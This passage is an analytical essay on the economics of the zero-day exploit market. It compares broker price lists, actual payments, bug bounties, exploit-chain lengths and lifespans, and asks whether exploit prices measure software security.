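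Finally, Williams was selling stolen goods. He might have accepted much less than an honest seller, because he had no production cost to recover and his contracts were in the name "John Taylor", so he could hardly sue a buyer who failed to pay. The code was worth far more to Trenchant, which had a list of approved government customers, than to Williams, who had one buyer. Williams estimated that Trenchant lost about $35 million on two of the tools. Prosecutors sought that amount in restitution, but the court settled on $10 million for the companies, on top of $1.3 million already ordered, as Zero Day later reported.

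The case also casts doubt on another advertised price. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that when the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, it also listed associated firms, including Advance Security Solutions, which has links to the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. This appears to be the new firm that offered $20 million for a smartphone attack in August 2025. If so, the two $20 million offers came from connected businesses and should not count as independent evidence of what buyers will pay.

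### From list price to income

The words "up to" explain only part of the gap between an advertised price and a seller's income. The rest depends on the contract.

Buyers usually test an exploit before they pay. Hacking Team had three days to check its first purchase from Toropov against the systems he had listed. When it tested the Adobe Reader exploit, the exploit failed on one version of Windows. Netragard pointed out that the specification had never included that version, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000.

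Buyers often pay in instalments that stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw, so the seller bears much of the risk of a fix. Netragard's contract split any price above $40,000 into one payment of half and two of a quarter each. Dowd told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that such terms are negotiable and vary between buyers.

Brokers also take a commission. The 2026 compilation gives rates of 15 to 17 per cent, citing several brokers. One of them, grugq, took 15 per cent for arranging the $250,000 iPhone exploit sale of 2012. A commission of that size cannot explain the more than sevenfold markup that a former US official described to DeSombre Bernsen. A middleman with that markup is buying the exploit outright and reselling it, probably after more engineering and at its own risk.

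A simple formula combines these terms. Suppose the parties agree on a price *P*, to be paid half at once and a quarter after each of the next two months. Let *a* be the chance that the exploit passes the buyer's test, *c* the commission, *s* the chance that the flaw survives any given month without a fix, and *m* the seller's cost of maintenance. The seller's expected income is:

*E* = *a*(1 − *c*)*P*(0.5 + 0.25*s* + 0.25*s*²) − *m*

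If an exploit is priced at $100,000, with an 80 per cent chance of passing, a 15 per cent commission and a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month, the seller can expect about $63,000 before maintenance. If the monthly chance of survival drops to 50 per cent, this falls to about $47,000. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how a seller's expected income can fall while the advertised price stays the same.

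Maintenance can be a large cost. A browser update may break an exploit without fixing the underlying flaw, and Dowd says the seller must sometimes rewrite crucial parts. A maintenance contract would generally require the seller to get around a modest new mitigation at no extra charge, but it normally wouldn't cover an entirely new layer of protection on a new phone. Some sellers sell an exploit once and leave maintenance to the buyer. Others sell subscriptions, in which the customer pays for continued access to working exploits for a product such as Chrome and the seller replaces them as they fail.

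A non-exclusive sale brings a lower price, but the seller can sell the exploit again. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, so he earned more from non-exclusive sales only if he found more than three buyers. Another broker priced a Firefox exploit at $105,000 exclusive and $84,000 non-exclusive, so two non-exclusive sales would earn more than one exclusive sale.

Because so many terms affect payment, there is probably no standard discount from the list price. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* proposes that brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximums, but offers no adequate evidence for that range. In its leading example, the Williams case, the payment was less than 1 per cent of the advertised maximum by the paper's own calculation.

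Whether the discount changes over time matters more to a forecast than how large it is. If brokers always paid half their list price, list prices and payments would grow at the same rate. But if the share paid fell from 80 per cent in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024, the estimated growth in the price of a Chrome sandbox escape would drop from 18 per cent a year to about 9. The documented sales are too few and too different from one another to rule out such a fall.

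### Bounties and contest prizes

Software makers also advertise maximum payments, but what they pay is easier to interpret because the company pays once for a report and the finder has nothing to maintain afterwards.

Apple's first bounty programme, in 2016, offered up to $200,000, for flaws in the software that starts the phone. In 2019 Apple raised its top reward to $1 million, this time for a zero-click attack. In October 2025 it announced a rise to $2 million, with bonuses that can take the total above $5 million. The top reward for a zero-click attack therefore grew by about 12 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025. Apple (2025) increased several other rewards faster:

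| Attack on an Apple device | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click chain | $1M | $2M |
| One-click chain | $250,000 | $1M |
| Physical access to a locked device | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Escape from an app's sandbox, through to deeper protections | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Crowdfense advertises $7 million for a zero-click iPhone attack, which is still three and a half times Apple's basic reward. Apple's new maximum in the row for locked devices, the closest match to the San Bernardino case, is little more than half what the FBI reportedly paid in 2016 to get into a much older phone.

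Apple rarely pays anything near its maximum. It has awarded more than $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each. The largest individual rewards it mentions were $500,000, half the maximum at the time. Apple said nobody had ever demonstrated a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on downloaded software, or broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts. It now offers $100,000 for the first and $1 million for the second, though other buyers may offer more.

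Google's record for Chrome is longer. At its Pwnium contest in March 2012, it paid $60,000 each to two researchers who had fully compromised the browser. It now pays up to $250,000 for a full chain, about four times as much, or growth of 10 per cent a year. This rate deserves more weight than the steeper ones calculated from brokers' lists because it compares one buyer's price for roughly the same product over more than fourteen years. It is still imperfect, because Google sets its own rewards and doesn't need to match the market.

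Google does sometimes pay the top sum. In 2025 it paid one researcher $250,000 for an escape from Chrome's sandbox, more than Crowdfense had advertised for an escape the year before. That payment implies growth of about 15 per cent a year from the roughly $60,000 Hacking Team paid for Ching's exploit in 2015, or about 7 per cent a year from Netragard's claimed $120,000 in 2014. Neither rate is firm, because each compares only two payments by very different buyers, but both are below the 18 per cent estimated from list prices.

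On Android, the largest rewards have been harder to collect. Since 2019, Google has advertised rewards of $1 million for an attack on the security chip in its own Pixel phones. As of 2022, the most it had paid for an Android report was $605,000, for a chain of five vulnerabilities. Google paid $17.1 million in rewards across its products in 2025, but a rise in that total can reflect more reports as easily as larger rewards per report.

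Contests pay their advertised prizes more regularly, because competitors enter only when they have an exploit to demonstrate. At Pwn2Own in Vancouver in 2024, Manfred Paul won $202,500 for attacks on Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox. The largest part, $100,000, was for Firefox, where he also escaped the sandbox. Contest prizes come with publicity and perhaps future work, so a competitor may accept less money than a broker would pay for the same exploit.

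### Underground forums

Criminals also trade exploits on closed forums, where most visible prices are asking prices and don't show that anyone paid. In December 2005, Russian groups were offering code for an unfixed Windows flaw for $4,000, according to eWeek's *Hackers Selling Vista Zero-Day Exploit*. The 2026 compilation cites a more recent $30,000 listing for a Fortinet firewall exploit.

*Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of forum advertisements for exploits from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 per cent of the offers, WordPress (mostly its third-party plug-ins) for 15 per cent, and Google services for 5 per cent. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the advertisements that their exploit worked on current versions of the software, and BI.ZONE gave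 no independent confirmation of these claims. These forums are therefore a poor source for the price of a modern browser exploit chain. One seller offered a tool for taking over Google accounts after a single click. If it worked, it could give an attacker access to a victim's email without taking over the device.

BI.ZONE reports that some deals closed in under six hours, but outsiders can seldom confirm a sale or its price. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) infers from the disappearance of a seller's post that a stolen data set had probably been sold. Sellers can also delete a post because they have lost interest, fear the police or never had the goods.

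Buyers' requests give a better idea of what criminals want. Trend Micro's *AI時代に古い脆弱性のリスクが増大* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of the exploits requested on criminal forums were for flaws at least two years old. In February 2026, more than 270,000 systems still had a Windows flaw that had been public for six years. An attacker who can choose among such systems has little reason to pay for a zero-day.

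## Did exploits become dearer because attacks need more steps?

Extra attack steps, the usual explanation for rising exploit prices, can account for only part of the increase. Browser and phone makers kept adding barriers, so attackers had to combine more flaws to get the same result. By Mark Dowd's rough estimate, a chain of flaws needs five maintained parts instead of three, which would make it two-thirds more expensive if every part costs the same. But on the linked price lists, an iPhone attack became about nine times as expensive between 2015 and 2024. Most of that rise must have other causes, such as parts that are harder to build or stop working sooner, or buyers who want the data more.

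### What each barrier is for

Before 2015, Chrome could run pages from several websites in one renderer process, so an attacker needed only one flaw to steal a user's secrets from other sites. According to Google (2022), Chrome's developers then spent years moving websites into separate processes, a project called Site Isolation. Once that work was largely complete, a single flaw was "almost never sufficient to do anything really bad", and attackers generally needed at least two.

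Phones separate apps from one another in a similar way, so that a game can't read its owner's messages. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a report on firms that sell spyware to governments, describes a typical phone chain that ends with the attacker gaining full rights on the device. This last stage often involves the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls everything else. Kernel protections limit what attackers can do even after they reach it. Dowd told Security Cryptography Whatever that, because of these protections, iPhone attackers have had to add parts to their chains and yet get less control than they used to.

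Message filtering protects against zero-click attacks. A phone has to process an incoming message before its owner decides whether to open it, so Apple built BlastDoor, which handles the untrusted contents of iMessages in a confined process. Dowd compares it to the sandbox that Android's developers put around media-handling code in about 2015.

In September 2025, Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* described a different kind of defence, built into the iPhone 17's chip and software, that makes errors in how programs handle memory much harder to exploit. Apple says every known spyware chain against iPhones has relied on such errors. Its researchers tried to adapt real chains, six of which it lists, to the new protection and could not rebuild any of them, even after substituting new flaws for the old ones. Apple was testing its own product, but its tests included recent flaws that seemed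 most likely to remain exploitable, as well as old attacks.

Other researchers have since got past the protection. In May 2026 the research team Calif reported taking full control of a protected Mac with an exploit that combined two flaws. The team said it built the exploit with help from an AI model, less than a week after finding the flaws. The exploit required an existing user account on the Mac, so it was not the remote attack that a spyware firm would need. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that researchers later bypassed the protection on an iPhone too, and that Apple responded with an update.

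There is good evidence that mitigations can lengthen an exploit chain. *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms* (Lecigne, 2023) examines an attack on the newest version of Samsung's phone browser, which Samsung had built on an older version of Chromium. It concludes that the attackers would have needed more flaws if the browser had included Chromium's recent mitigations.

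The evidence that mitigations raise prices is more mixed. Apple doubled its top bounty a month after announcing its new memory protection, and said one reason was that research had become harder. But Crowdfense's top iPhone price was the same in early 2026 as in 2024. Its price for a desktop Chrome chain did not change between 2019 and 2024, although Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that Chrome gained several new defences in 2022.

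One possible reason is that attackers moved to other targets. Google counted 26 browser zero-days that attackers used in 2021 and 15 in 2022. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days across all products in 2025, and browsers accounted for less than a tenth of them. The researchers think browser defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding. If a product's defences make buyers look elsewhere, demand for attacks on that product can fall, and the price may not rise even though the work has become harder.

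### Chain lengths since 2012

Dowd recalls that a full compromise once took two flaws, one to get in remotely and one in the kernel. Sandboxes raised the number to three, and later iPhone protections raised it further. The published counts don't rise steadily, mainly because some of the earliest are among the highest.

At Google's first Pwnium contest, in March 2012, a researcher known as Pinkie Pie used six flaws to break out of Chrome's sandbox, according to Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012). The other winner, Sergey Glazunov, used more. Sonatype's *Pwnium Hacking Contest Winners Exploited 16 Chrome Zero-days* (2012) relayed an early count of roughly 10, and noted that Stuxnet, a computer worm some analysts had called groundbreaking, used only four. Chromium Blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012) later put Glazunov's total at about 14 "bugs, quirks and missed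 hardening opportunities".

That October, Pinkie Pie broke Chrome again, this time with two flaws, according to MajorGeeks' *Pwnium 2*. Google paid $60,000 for each of the three exploits, although one used two flaws, another six and the third about 14. Apple also bases its bounties on what an attack achieves, regardless of the route it takes.

Most later counts come from spyware that investigators caught. SecurityWeek describes Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits that make up five full iPhone chains. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm Sekoia that found a two-flaw iPhone chain on compromised websites. Defenders also build chains to test their own products. Google Project Zero (2026), which looks for flaws before attackers can use them, needed two flaws for a zero-click attack on Google's Pixel phone.

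The table gives the date of each contest, discovery or report.

| Date | Target | Builder or user | Reported count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2012 | Chrome | Contest entrant | 6 flaws | Chromium Blog |
| Mar 2012 | Chrome | Contest entrant | About 14 flaws, quirks and gaps | Chromium Blog |
| Oct 2012 | Chrome | Contest entrant | 2 flaws | MajorGeeks |
| Nov 2022 | iPhone | Spyware operator | 2 flaws and a bypass technique | Lecigne |
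| Nov 2022 | Chrome on Android | Spyware operator | 3 flaws | Lecigne |
| Dec 2022 | Samsung's browser | Spyware operator | 4 flaws, plus at least 2 that leaked information | Lecigne |
| Feb 2024 | Phones in general | Spyware firms | Often 3 or 4 zero-days | Google |
| 2024–2025 | Photos on Samsung phones | Unidentified | 1 flaw | Charrier and colleagues |
| 2025 | Chrome on Android | Unidentified | 3 flaws in each of two chains | Charrier and colleagues |
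| Jan 2026 | Pixel phone, zero-click | Google researchers | 2 flaws | Google Project Zero |
| Mar 2026 | iPhone (Coruna) | Spies, then criminals | 23 exploits in 5 chains | SecurityWeek |
| Oct 2026 | iPhone with outdated software | Suspected Russian spies | 2 flaws | *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* |

These sources count different things. Glazunov's 14 include design quirks that nobody would sell as an exploit, while Lecigne's figure for the iPhone leaves out a technique that Dowd might well count as a part. Coruna averages 4.6 exploits per chain, but some may be alternatives for different phone models. The attacks also had different goals. Pinkie Pie had to escape from a desktop browser, while most of the phone chains also gained full control of the device.

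The record includes only chains that someone caught or chose to disclose. Google knew of no zero-day attacks on Chromium-based browsers between 2015 and 2018, but it doubted that none had occurred and warned that such data "suffers from sampling bias". Zero-click attacks are especially hard to catch because they are brief and often leave no visible sign. According to Google, nobody publicly disclosed a newly detected zero-click attack in 2022, although several attackers were using them. The table therefore probably omits the most expensive chains most often.

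Better detection can also make exploit chains appear to get longer. Charrier and colleagues found more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, when investigators sometimes recovered only a fragment or a single flaw. If investigators recover one flaw from a three-flaw chain in one year and all three in another, the count triples even though the attack has not changed.

### How extra steps add to the cost

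At any one time, buyers pay more for attacks that go further. Apple offers up to $300,000 for an attack that takes over the iPhone browser's rendering process and escapes its sandbox. It offers $1 million if the attack then runs unapproved code with any permissions the attacker chooses.

Dowd told Security Cryptography Whatever that some firms sell only single components, which agencies then try to combine with components from other sellers. Combining them often takes a great deal of engineering because each exploit has its own constraints. A three-part chain has two joins and a five-part chain has four. If each join takes the same amount of work, going from three parts to five doubles the work of joining them, though the number of parts rises by only two-thirds.

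A longer chain also breaks more often. If each part has a probability *p* of surviving a quarter of a year, and the parts fail independently, a chain of *n* parts survives the quarter with probability:

*S* = *p*ⁿ

The table uses an invented survival probability of 0.9 per part. The last column counts the quarter in which the chain breaks.

| Parts | Chance that all survive a quarter | Chance that all survive a year | Average time to first failure |
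|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 43% | 5.3 quarters |
| 3 | 73% | 28% | 3.7 quarters |
| 5 | 59% | 12% | 2.4 quarters |

The cost of these failures depends on how much of the chain the seller can save. If the seller has to replace only the failed part, a three-part chain needs an average of 0.3 new parts per quarter and a five-part chain needs 0.5, or two-thirds more. If any failure makes the whole chain useless, the averages are 0.81 and 2.05, so the five-part chain costs about two and a half times as much to maintain.

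Dowd's account is closer to the first case, because a seller who loses one component can keep the others and look for a replacement. Apple hopes its new memory protection will bring about the second case by making chains so fragile that breaking one step often forces attackers to start again with entirely new flaws.

Replacement parts can be cheap if the software maker fixed the old flaw badly, because a seller whose exploit stops working may need only a variant of that flaw. Google found that 17 of the 41 zero-days it recorded attackers using in 2022 were variants of flaws that were already public. Good researchers can also find new flaws quickly. Google Project Zero found one of its two Pixel flaws in less than two days and the other in less than one, though those times don't include turning the flaws into a working chain.

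Shorter lifespans can add as much to the cost as extra parts. Dowd says that about ten years earlier, exploits often lasted a long time because defenders rarely caught them and introduced new mitigations less often. Suppose each part had a 95% chance of surviving a quarter then and has a 90% chance now. A three-part chain would have needed an average of 0.15 new parts per quarter, while a five-part chain today would need 0.5, making upkeep 3.3 times as expensive. The shorter lifespan doubles the cost, and the extra parts raise it by another two-thirds.

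These calculations assume that parts fail independently, but the parts often fail together. Sellers tend to find the best way to achieve a result and reuse it in most of their exploits. Dowd says a single change to the target software can disable all 20 exploits a seller holds for it. This is one reason he doubts that the US National Security Agency has a stockpile of 50 Chrome exploits. Each would need constant upkeep, and many could fail on the same day.

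When parts tend to fail together, a long chain survives more often than the table suggests. If all the parts always survive or fail together, a chain of any length has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each quarter. Suppose instead that an update has a 5 per cent chance each quarter of breaking every part at once, and that each part still has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, including that risk. A three-part chain then survives the quarter 81 per cent of the time and a five-part chain 72 per cent, so the gap between them narrows from 14 percentage points to about 8.

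A spare exploit chain helps a seller less if it is likely to fail along with the first. One five-part chain has a 59 per cent chance of surviving the quarter, and with two independent chains, the chance that at least one survives is 83 per cent. If both depend on the same techniques and always fail together, the chance stays at 59 per cent and the money spent on the spare is wasted. Exploits held by different sellers can also fail together. Google reported that attackers were independently using the same flaw more often, so one fix was increasingly likely to break someone else's exploit too. Such a fix could raise prices for a while, because several sellers would lose their stock at once.

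### The $10 million prediction

Dowd began predicting in about 2018 that the price of a full chain would exceed $10 million and that far fewer people would have access to one. Crowdfense, the most credible broker, was then offering up to $3 million. Its 2024 list offers up to $9 million for a full chain delivered by text message, which is close to his figure. Apple's top bounty is still well below $10 million, even with bonuses. The only public offers above $10 million are two $20 million offers from Operation Zero and an apparently connected firm, and nobody has documented a payment of that size for a single chain.

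There is less support for the prediction that fewer people would have access. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of 2025's zero-days to spyware firms than to governments' own espionage groups, the first time this had happened since Google began tracking zero-days. They concluded that more customers than ever could get such attacks. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a forum post that quotes Google's findings, describes a full iPhone exploit chain that several spyware firms and suspected state hackers had been using since at least November 2025.

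Coruna spread even further. Its first user was a customer of a spyware firm, followed by suspected Russian spies and then criminals operating from China, according to a Google report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google's Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026). Google did not know how the kit had changed hands, but inferred an active market for "second hand" exploits. Dowd may still be right about chains that work on the newest phones, since those chains could be scarce even while older ones circulate widely.

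### Cheaper routes past the barriers

Attackers do not always need to cross every barrier. Dowd expected that as full chains became more expensive, some customers would settle for partial access. In the attack on Samsung phones that Charrier and colleagues describe, a single flaw let attackers get at all the images and videos in a phone's shared media library without taking control of the rest of the phone. Kernel protections do not raise the cost of such an attack for a buyer who only wants someone's photos.

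A single flaw can also cross more than one barrier. In the iPhone attack that Lecigne examined, one flaw both escaped the sandbox and gave the attackers higher privileges, which would normally be two separate stages. Barriers that depend on the same piece of software add less protection than the same number of independent barriers. All of the browser sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues examined targeted parts of the operating system or the device's hardware, rather than the browser sandbox itself.

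An old exploit is often the cheapest way in. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* reports that all the flaws in Sekoia's investigation already had fixes and that phones with the latest software were safe. The attackers still compromised or copied prominent websites in four countries to reach people who hadn't updated. Google's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* describes an earlier campaign, run through Mongolian government websites in 2023 and 2024, that used exploits identical or very similar to ones two spyware firms had used before. Those flaws also had fixes by the time of the campaign.

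Criminals have also benefited. In October 2026 the security company iVerify described a new variant of DarkSword that affected unpatched iPhones (Mendes, 2026, *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones*). A month later, AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) covered a security report in which criminal attacks accounted for most detections of sophisticated iPhone spyware.

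Some users can't protect themselves by updating because the fix hasn't reached their phone. The chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in its graphics software in January 2022, when attackers were already known to be using it. According to Google, the fix did not appear in Android's security bulletin until June 2023, and attackers used the flaw against Samsung's browser in between. Chrome's developers can distribute fixes themselves, and Google reported in 2022 that they had cut the time between fixing a flaw in Chrome's public code and delivering the fix to users from 35 days to an average of 18. During that time, anyone can study the fix and attack users who don't have it yet, without discovering the flaw themselves or buying a zero-day.

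## Does a higher price mean a more secure system?

A high exploit price is weak evidence that a system is secure, but a sale at a low price is good evidence that it is not. The first proposal to measure security by price was for a market with strict rules, and the exploit trade follows few of them.

### When an unclaimed reward is evidence of security

Schechter treats an unclaimed reward as a lower bound on the cost to break a product. A company that sets a fixed reward too high overpays for every easy flaw, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. A finder who waits for a higher reward risks losing it to a rival who reports the same flaw first, so the company should rarely pay more than the flaw would have cost the next-best finder to discover.

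Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, described this scheme as an auction with one buyer and many sellers. The reward climbs until someone accepts it, then drops back to its starting level for the next flaw. Ozment's analysis implies that an unclaimed reward is good evidence of security only under certain conditions:

- Many capable people must be looking for flaws, and they must compete. Learning a complex product takes time that testers may never recoup, and those who find flaws could agree to hold them back until the reward rises.
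- The offer must stay open. A company that promises $20,000 for any flaw has to keep paying and keep fixing, even if customers turn up a rush of new flaws by using the product in ways its testers did not foresee.
- Everyone must agree on what is for sale. In Schechter's scheme, a trusted third party ranks each flaw by severity, and the finder has to supply a program that demonstrates it.
- Nobody else may offer more. The company will not hear about a flaw that is worth more to a criminal than the reward.

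A finder who reports a flaw can also sell it to attackers before the fix is ready. Ozment proposes withholding part of the reward if attackers use the flaw in the meantime, but concedes that this would not fully prevent resale.

Exploit brokers meet almost none of these conditions. They can turn down any exploit, and they don't publish their purchases, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has claimed an offer. The goods also vary. Dowd told Security Cryptography Whatever that vulnerabilities, unlike burgers, are all different and that their appeal depends on the customer's mission.

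Rainer Böhme called the existing market for vulnerabilities "neither structured nor liquid" in the abstract of a 2005 talk, *Vulnerability markets*. In a liquid market, people trade often enough for the price to reflect what they currently know. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) summarises Böhme's comparison of several market designs, in which he favoured insurance against attacks and "exploit derivatives". These derivatives are contracts that pay out if, for example, someone breaks a named product by a set date, so their prices reflect how likely traders think that is. Böhme considered derivatives the more timely indicator, and insurance less efficient because it probably costs more to arrange. Brokers' price lists, by comparison, can go years without an update.

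The same post applied Schechter's idea to a Windows exploit that two or three Russian groups were selling for $4,000 in December 2005. Attacks on the flaw soon appeared on thousands of websites. The $4,000 price was probably an accurate ceiling on the cost of breaking Windows that month, but it was a poor guide to the exploit's value because each group could sell it many times.

### How a price can double while the software stays the same

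Usefulness to the buyer is only one factor in Pesoli and colleagues' price formula, but a hypothetical auction shows how changing it alone can double the price.

Suppose a firm has the only exploit of its kind for a certain phone, and two agencies want exclusive rights to it. In an ascending auction, the winner pays slightly more than the most the loser would pay. Agency A always has the higher limit in this example, so Agency B's limit sets the price.

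| Situation | Production cost | Agency A's limit | Agency B's limit | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $600,000 | $3M | $1M | About $1M |
| A crisis makes Agency B keener | $600,000 | $3M | $2M | About $2M |
| The phone becomes harder to attack | $900,000 | $3M | $1M | About $1M |

The crisis doubles the price although the attack is no harder. The better-protected phone costs 50% more to attack, but the price stays the same. The firm needs a higher price to stay in business only when the production cost passes $1 million. The price could also fall without any change to the phone, for instance if Agency B learned it could get the same messages from a backup.

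*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites someone familiar with the trade who said that governments paid about a hundred times as much for Tor Browser exploits as bounty programmes paid for Firefox flaws. Tor Browser, which people use to hide their identity online, shares most of its code with Firefox. Part of the gap exists because governments bought working exploits, while bounty programmes bought reports. But the difficulty of the attack probably can't explain a hundredfold difference between such similar programs, whereas a government's interest in people who hide their identity could.

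Ablon and Bogart also estimated the labour cost of an exploit. They put a developer's time at about $805 a day, based on a $150,000 salary plus 40 per cent for the employer's other costs, spread over 261 working days a year. Developers they interviewed said finding a flaw took about 21 working days on average, and the median time to build the exploit was about 16 working days. The labour therefore cost roughly $30,000, while most exploits sold to governments for $50,000 to $100,000. They concluded that most of the price reflected scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer.

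This conclusion depends on leaving out failed searches. If three searches in four found nothing and took just as long, each working exploit would take about 102 days of labour and cost $82,000. Failed searches alone could then explain the whole gap. The estimate is also an average over many kinds of software. People DeSombre Bernsen interviewed more recently said the work takes six to eighteen months for a widely used product, which would cost $105,000 to $315,000 at the same salary. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome. A chain needs several exploits, so labour could make up a small or large share of that price.

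### Why Android overtook the iPhone in 2019

When Zerodium priced Android attacks above iPhone attacks in September 2019, it explained that iPhone exploits had flooded the market, while Android had become harder to attack. If that explanation is right, the price ranking reversed because the phones' relative security did, as we would expect if price measures security.

The flood of iPhone exploits could also have come from more researchers specialising in the iPhone, since its exploits had fetched the highest prices for years. More specialists would produce more exploits even if the phone's defences were no weaker. Demand could also explain the new prices, because a broker whose customers already have several iPhone exploits has little use for another. Android phones come from many manufacturers, so an exploit that works on most of them is harder to build than one for the iPhone. Price lists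 are also advertisements, so Zerodium may have set the new prices to attract more Android researchers.

The reversal in Zerodium's prices probably had more to do with what its suppliers were sending it than with which phone was more secure. Zerodium cut only its one-click iPhone price. If the whole phone had become easier to attack, the zero-click price should have come under pressure too. Crowdfense's prices were the same for both phones that year, and by 2024 its iPhone price was higher.

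The price cut still matters to iPhone owners. When several sellers have working exploits, whether because of weaker code or more skilled researchers, a government can get into an iPhone for less money, so the cost to break the phone, in Schechter's sense, has fallen.

### Cheap devices that guard valuable networks

Firewalls and remote-access gateways sit between an office network and the internet. TrendAI's 2026 report on these devices notes that exploits for them are cheap compared with phone exploit chains, yet can give an attacker access to an organisation's whole network. One forum seller asked $30,000 for an exploit for a Fortinet firewall, a fiftieth of Crowdfense's price for a desktop Chrome chain.

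Attackers use such openings heavily. Pesoli and colleagues note that Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025 and found 48 per cent of them, or about 43, in business technology, which includes these devices. Fewer than nine were in browsers. Here a low price goes with weak security, but it doesn't show how much an attacker stands to gain. An exploit can be cheap even when the access it gives to a company's network is worth millions, because the attacker has plenty of other ways in.

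For the company, the cost to break its defences is the cost of the cheapest route:

*C* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Each *c* is the expected cost of one route. Suppose a browser chain costs $1.5 million, a firewall exploit $30,000 and a working stolen password $5,000. The company's cost to break is $5,000, the cheapest of the three. The company is no safer if the browser chain doubles in price. If it makes stolen passwords useless, its cost to break rises to $30,000, although no exploit price has changed.

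Attackers choose between such routes. Pesoli and colleagues cite a Verizon survey in which 20 per cent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 22 per cent with stolen or misused login details and 16 per cent with phishing (tricking people with fake messages). In Mandiant's investigations, the corresponding shares were 33, 16 and 14 per cent. The two companies see different victims, so neither set of figures describes all attackers. Most of the exploitation in such data involves known flaws, which attackers can use without paying zero-day prices.

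Substitution also happens within a single program. Ablon and Bogart report that exploit developers moved from attacking the stack, a relatively simple region of a program's memory, to the more complicated heap after software makers added protections that made the stack harder to attack. The developers in the group they studied kept producing exploits for memory errors at the same rate, and each one took the same amount of time as before.

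### Counting zero-days in attacks

There is mixed evidence that attackers use fewer zero-days against a product when its exploits become more expensive, as one might expect if price tracked security. Google's yearly count of browser zero-days fell between 2021 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, Crowdfense raised its price for Chrome on Android by half, which fits that expectation, but did not change its price for desktop Chrome. Google's count across all products rose from 41 in 2022 to 90 in 2025, while the advertised prices of phone and messaging exploits also rose, so attackers were evidently not short of zero-days.

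These counts are a poor measure of security because they depend on how many zero-days investigators detect as well as how many attackers use. Suppose attackers use 200 zero-days in one year and investigators discover 30 per cent of them, for a count of 60. If attackers use 150 the next year and investigators discover 60 per cent, the count rises to 90 even though attackers used a quarter fewer.

Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers with high-end exploits often choose targets that do not show up in ordinary breach data. Software makers also fix some of the flaws without anyone publicly reconstructing the attack. A low count of recorded attacks on a product can therefore mean that it is hard to attack, that few people want to attack it, or that its attackers hide well.

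The number of zero-days also depends on how they are defined. In 2025, the security company VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws. Attackers had exploited 28.96 per cent of them, or about 256, on or before the day the flaw was published. That is nearly three times Google's 90, but VulnCheck goes by the publication date, while Google goes by whether a fix existed. Neither figure shows how many people an attack affected, so a zero-day used against one journalist counts the same as one used against thousands of firms.

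Trading activity may be a better warning of attacks than price. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal exploit market, found a strong correlation between market activity and the likelihood that attackers would use an exploit. The finding may not apply to governments' suppliers, who try to keep their exploits rare.

### How long zero-days last

Ablon and Bogart had access to a private group's records of its exploits, which outside researchers seldom see. The records covered more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, and the public still did not know about more than half of them.

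On average, an exploit and its underlying flaw lasted an estimated 6.9 years after the group found the flaw, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter did not last much beyond eighteen months. The average comes from a model in which an outsider has the same chance of finding and publicising the flaw in every year. If *h* is that yearly rate, the share of exploits that survive for *t* years is:

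*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−*ht*)

The average life is 1/*h*, so the estimated *h* of 0.145 gives 6.9 years. The data support the early part of this curve better than the late part. About half of the exploits survived for five years, but only three of the 127 in the analysis were still under observation after nine years, so the estimate that a quarter last longer than 9.5 years is largely an extrapolation.

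Better security can lower the price of an exploit, because an exploit is worth less if it will stop working sooner. Suppose access to a phone is worth $500,000 a year to an agency. The agency would pay up to $2 million for an exploit it expects to last four years. If the phone's maker gets better at finding flaws and exploits last only one year, the agency would pay at most $500,000 for each. But four years of access would then take four exploits. If each costs $400,000 to produce, the production cost of that access would rise from $400,000 to $1.6 million.

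Ablon and Bogart also estimated that in a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the group's stockpile. The figure was under 1 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the full fourteen years, so a rediscovery rate means little without its time period. The rate also depends on which exploits are counted. The stockpile included old exploits and some for software that was no longer maintained. Among the 127 exploits in the survival analysis, outsiders found an estimated 21 per cent within a year of the group finding them.

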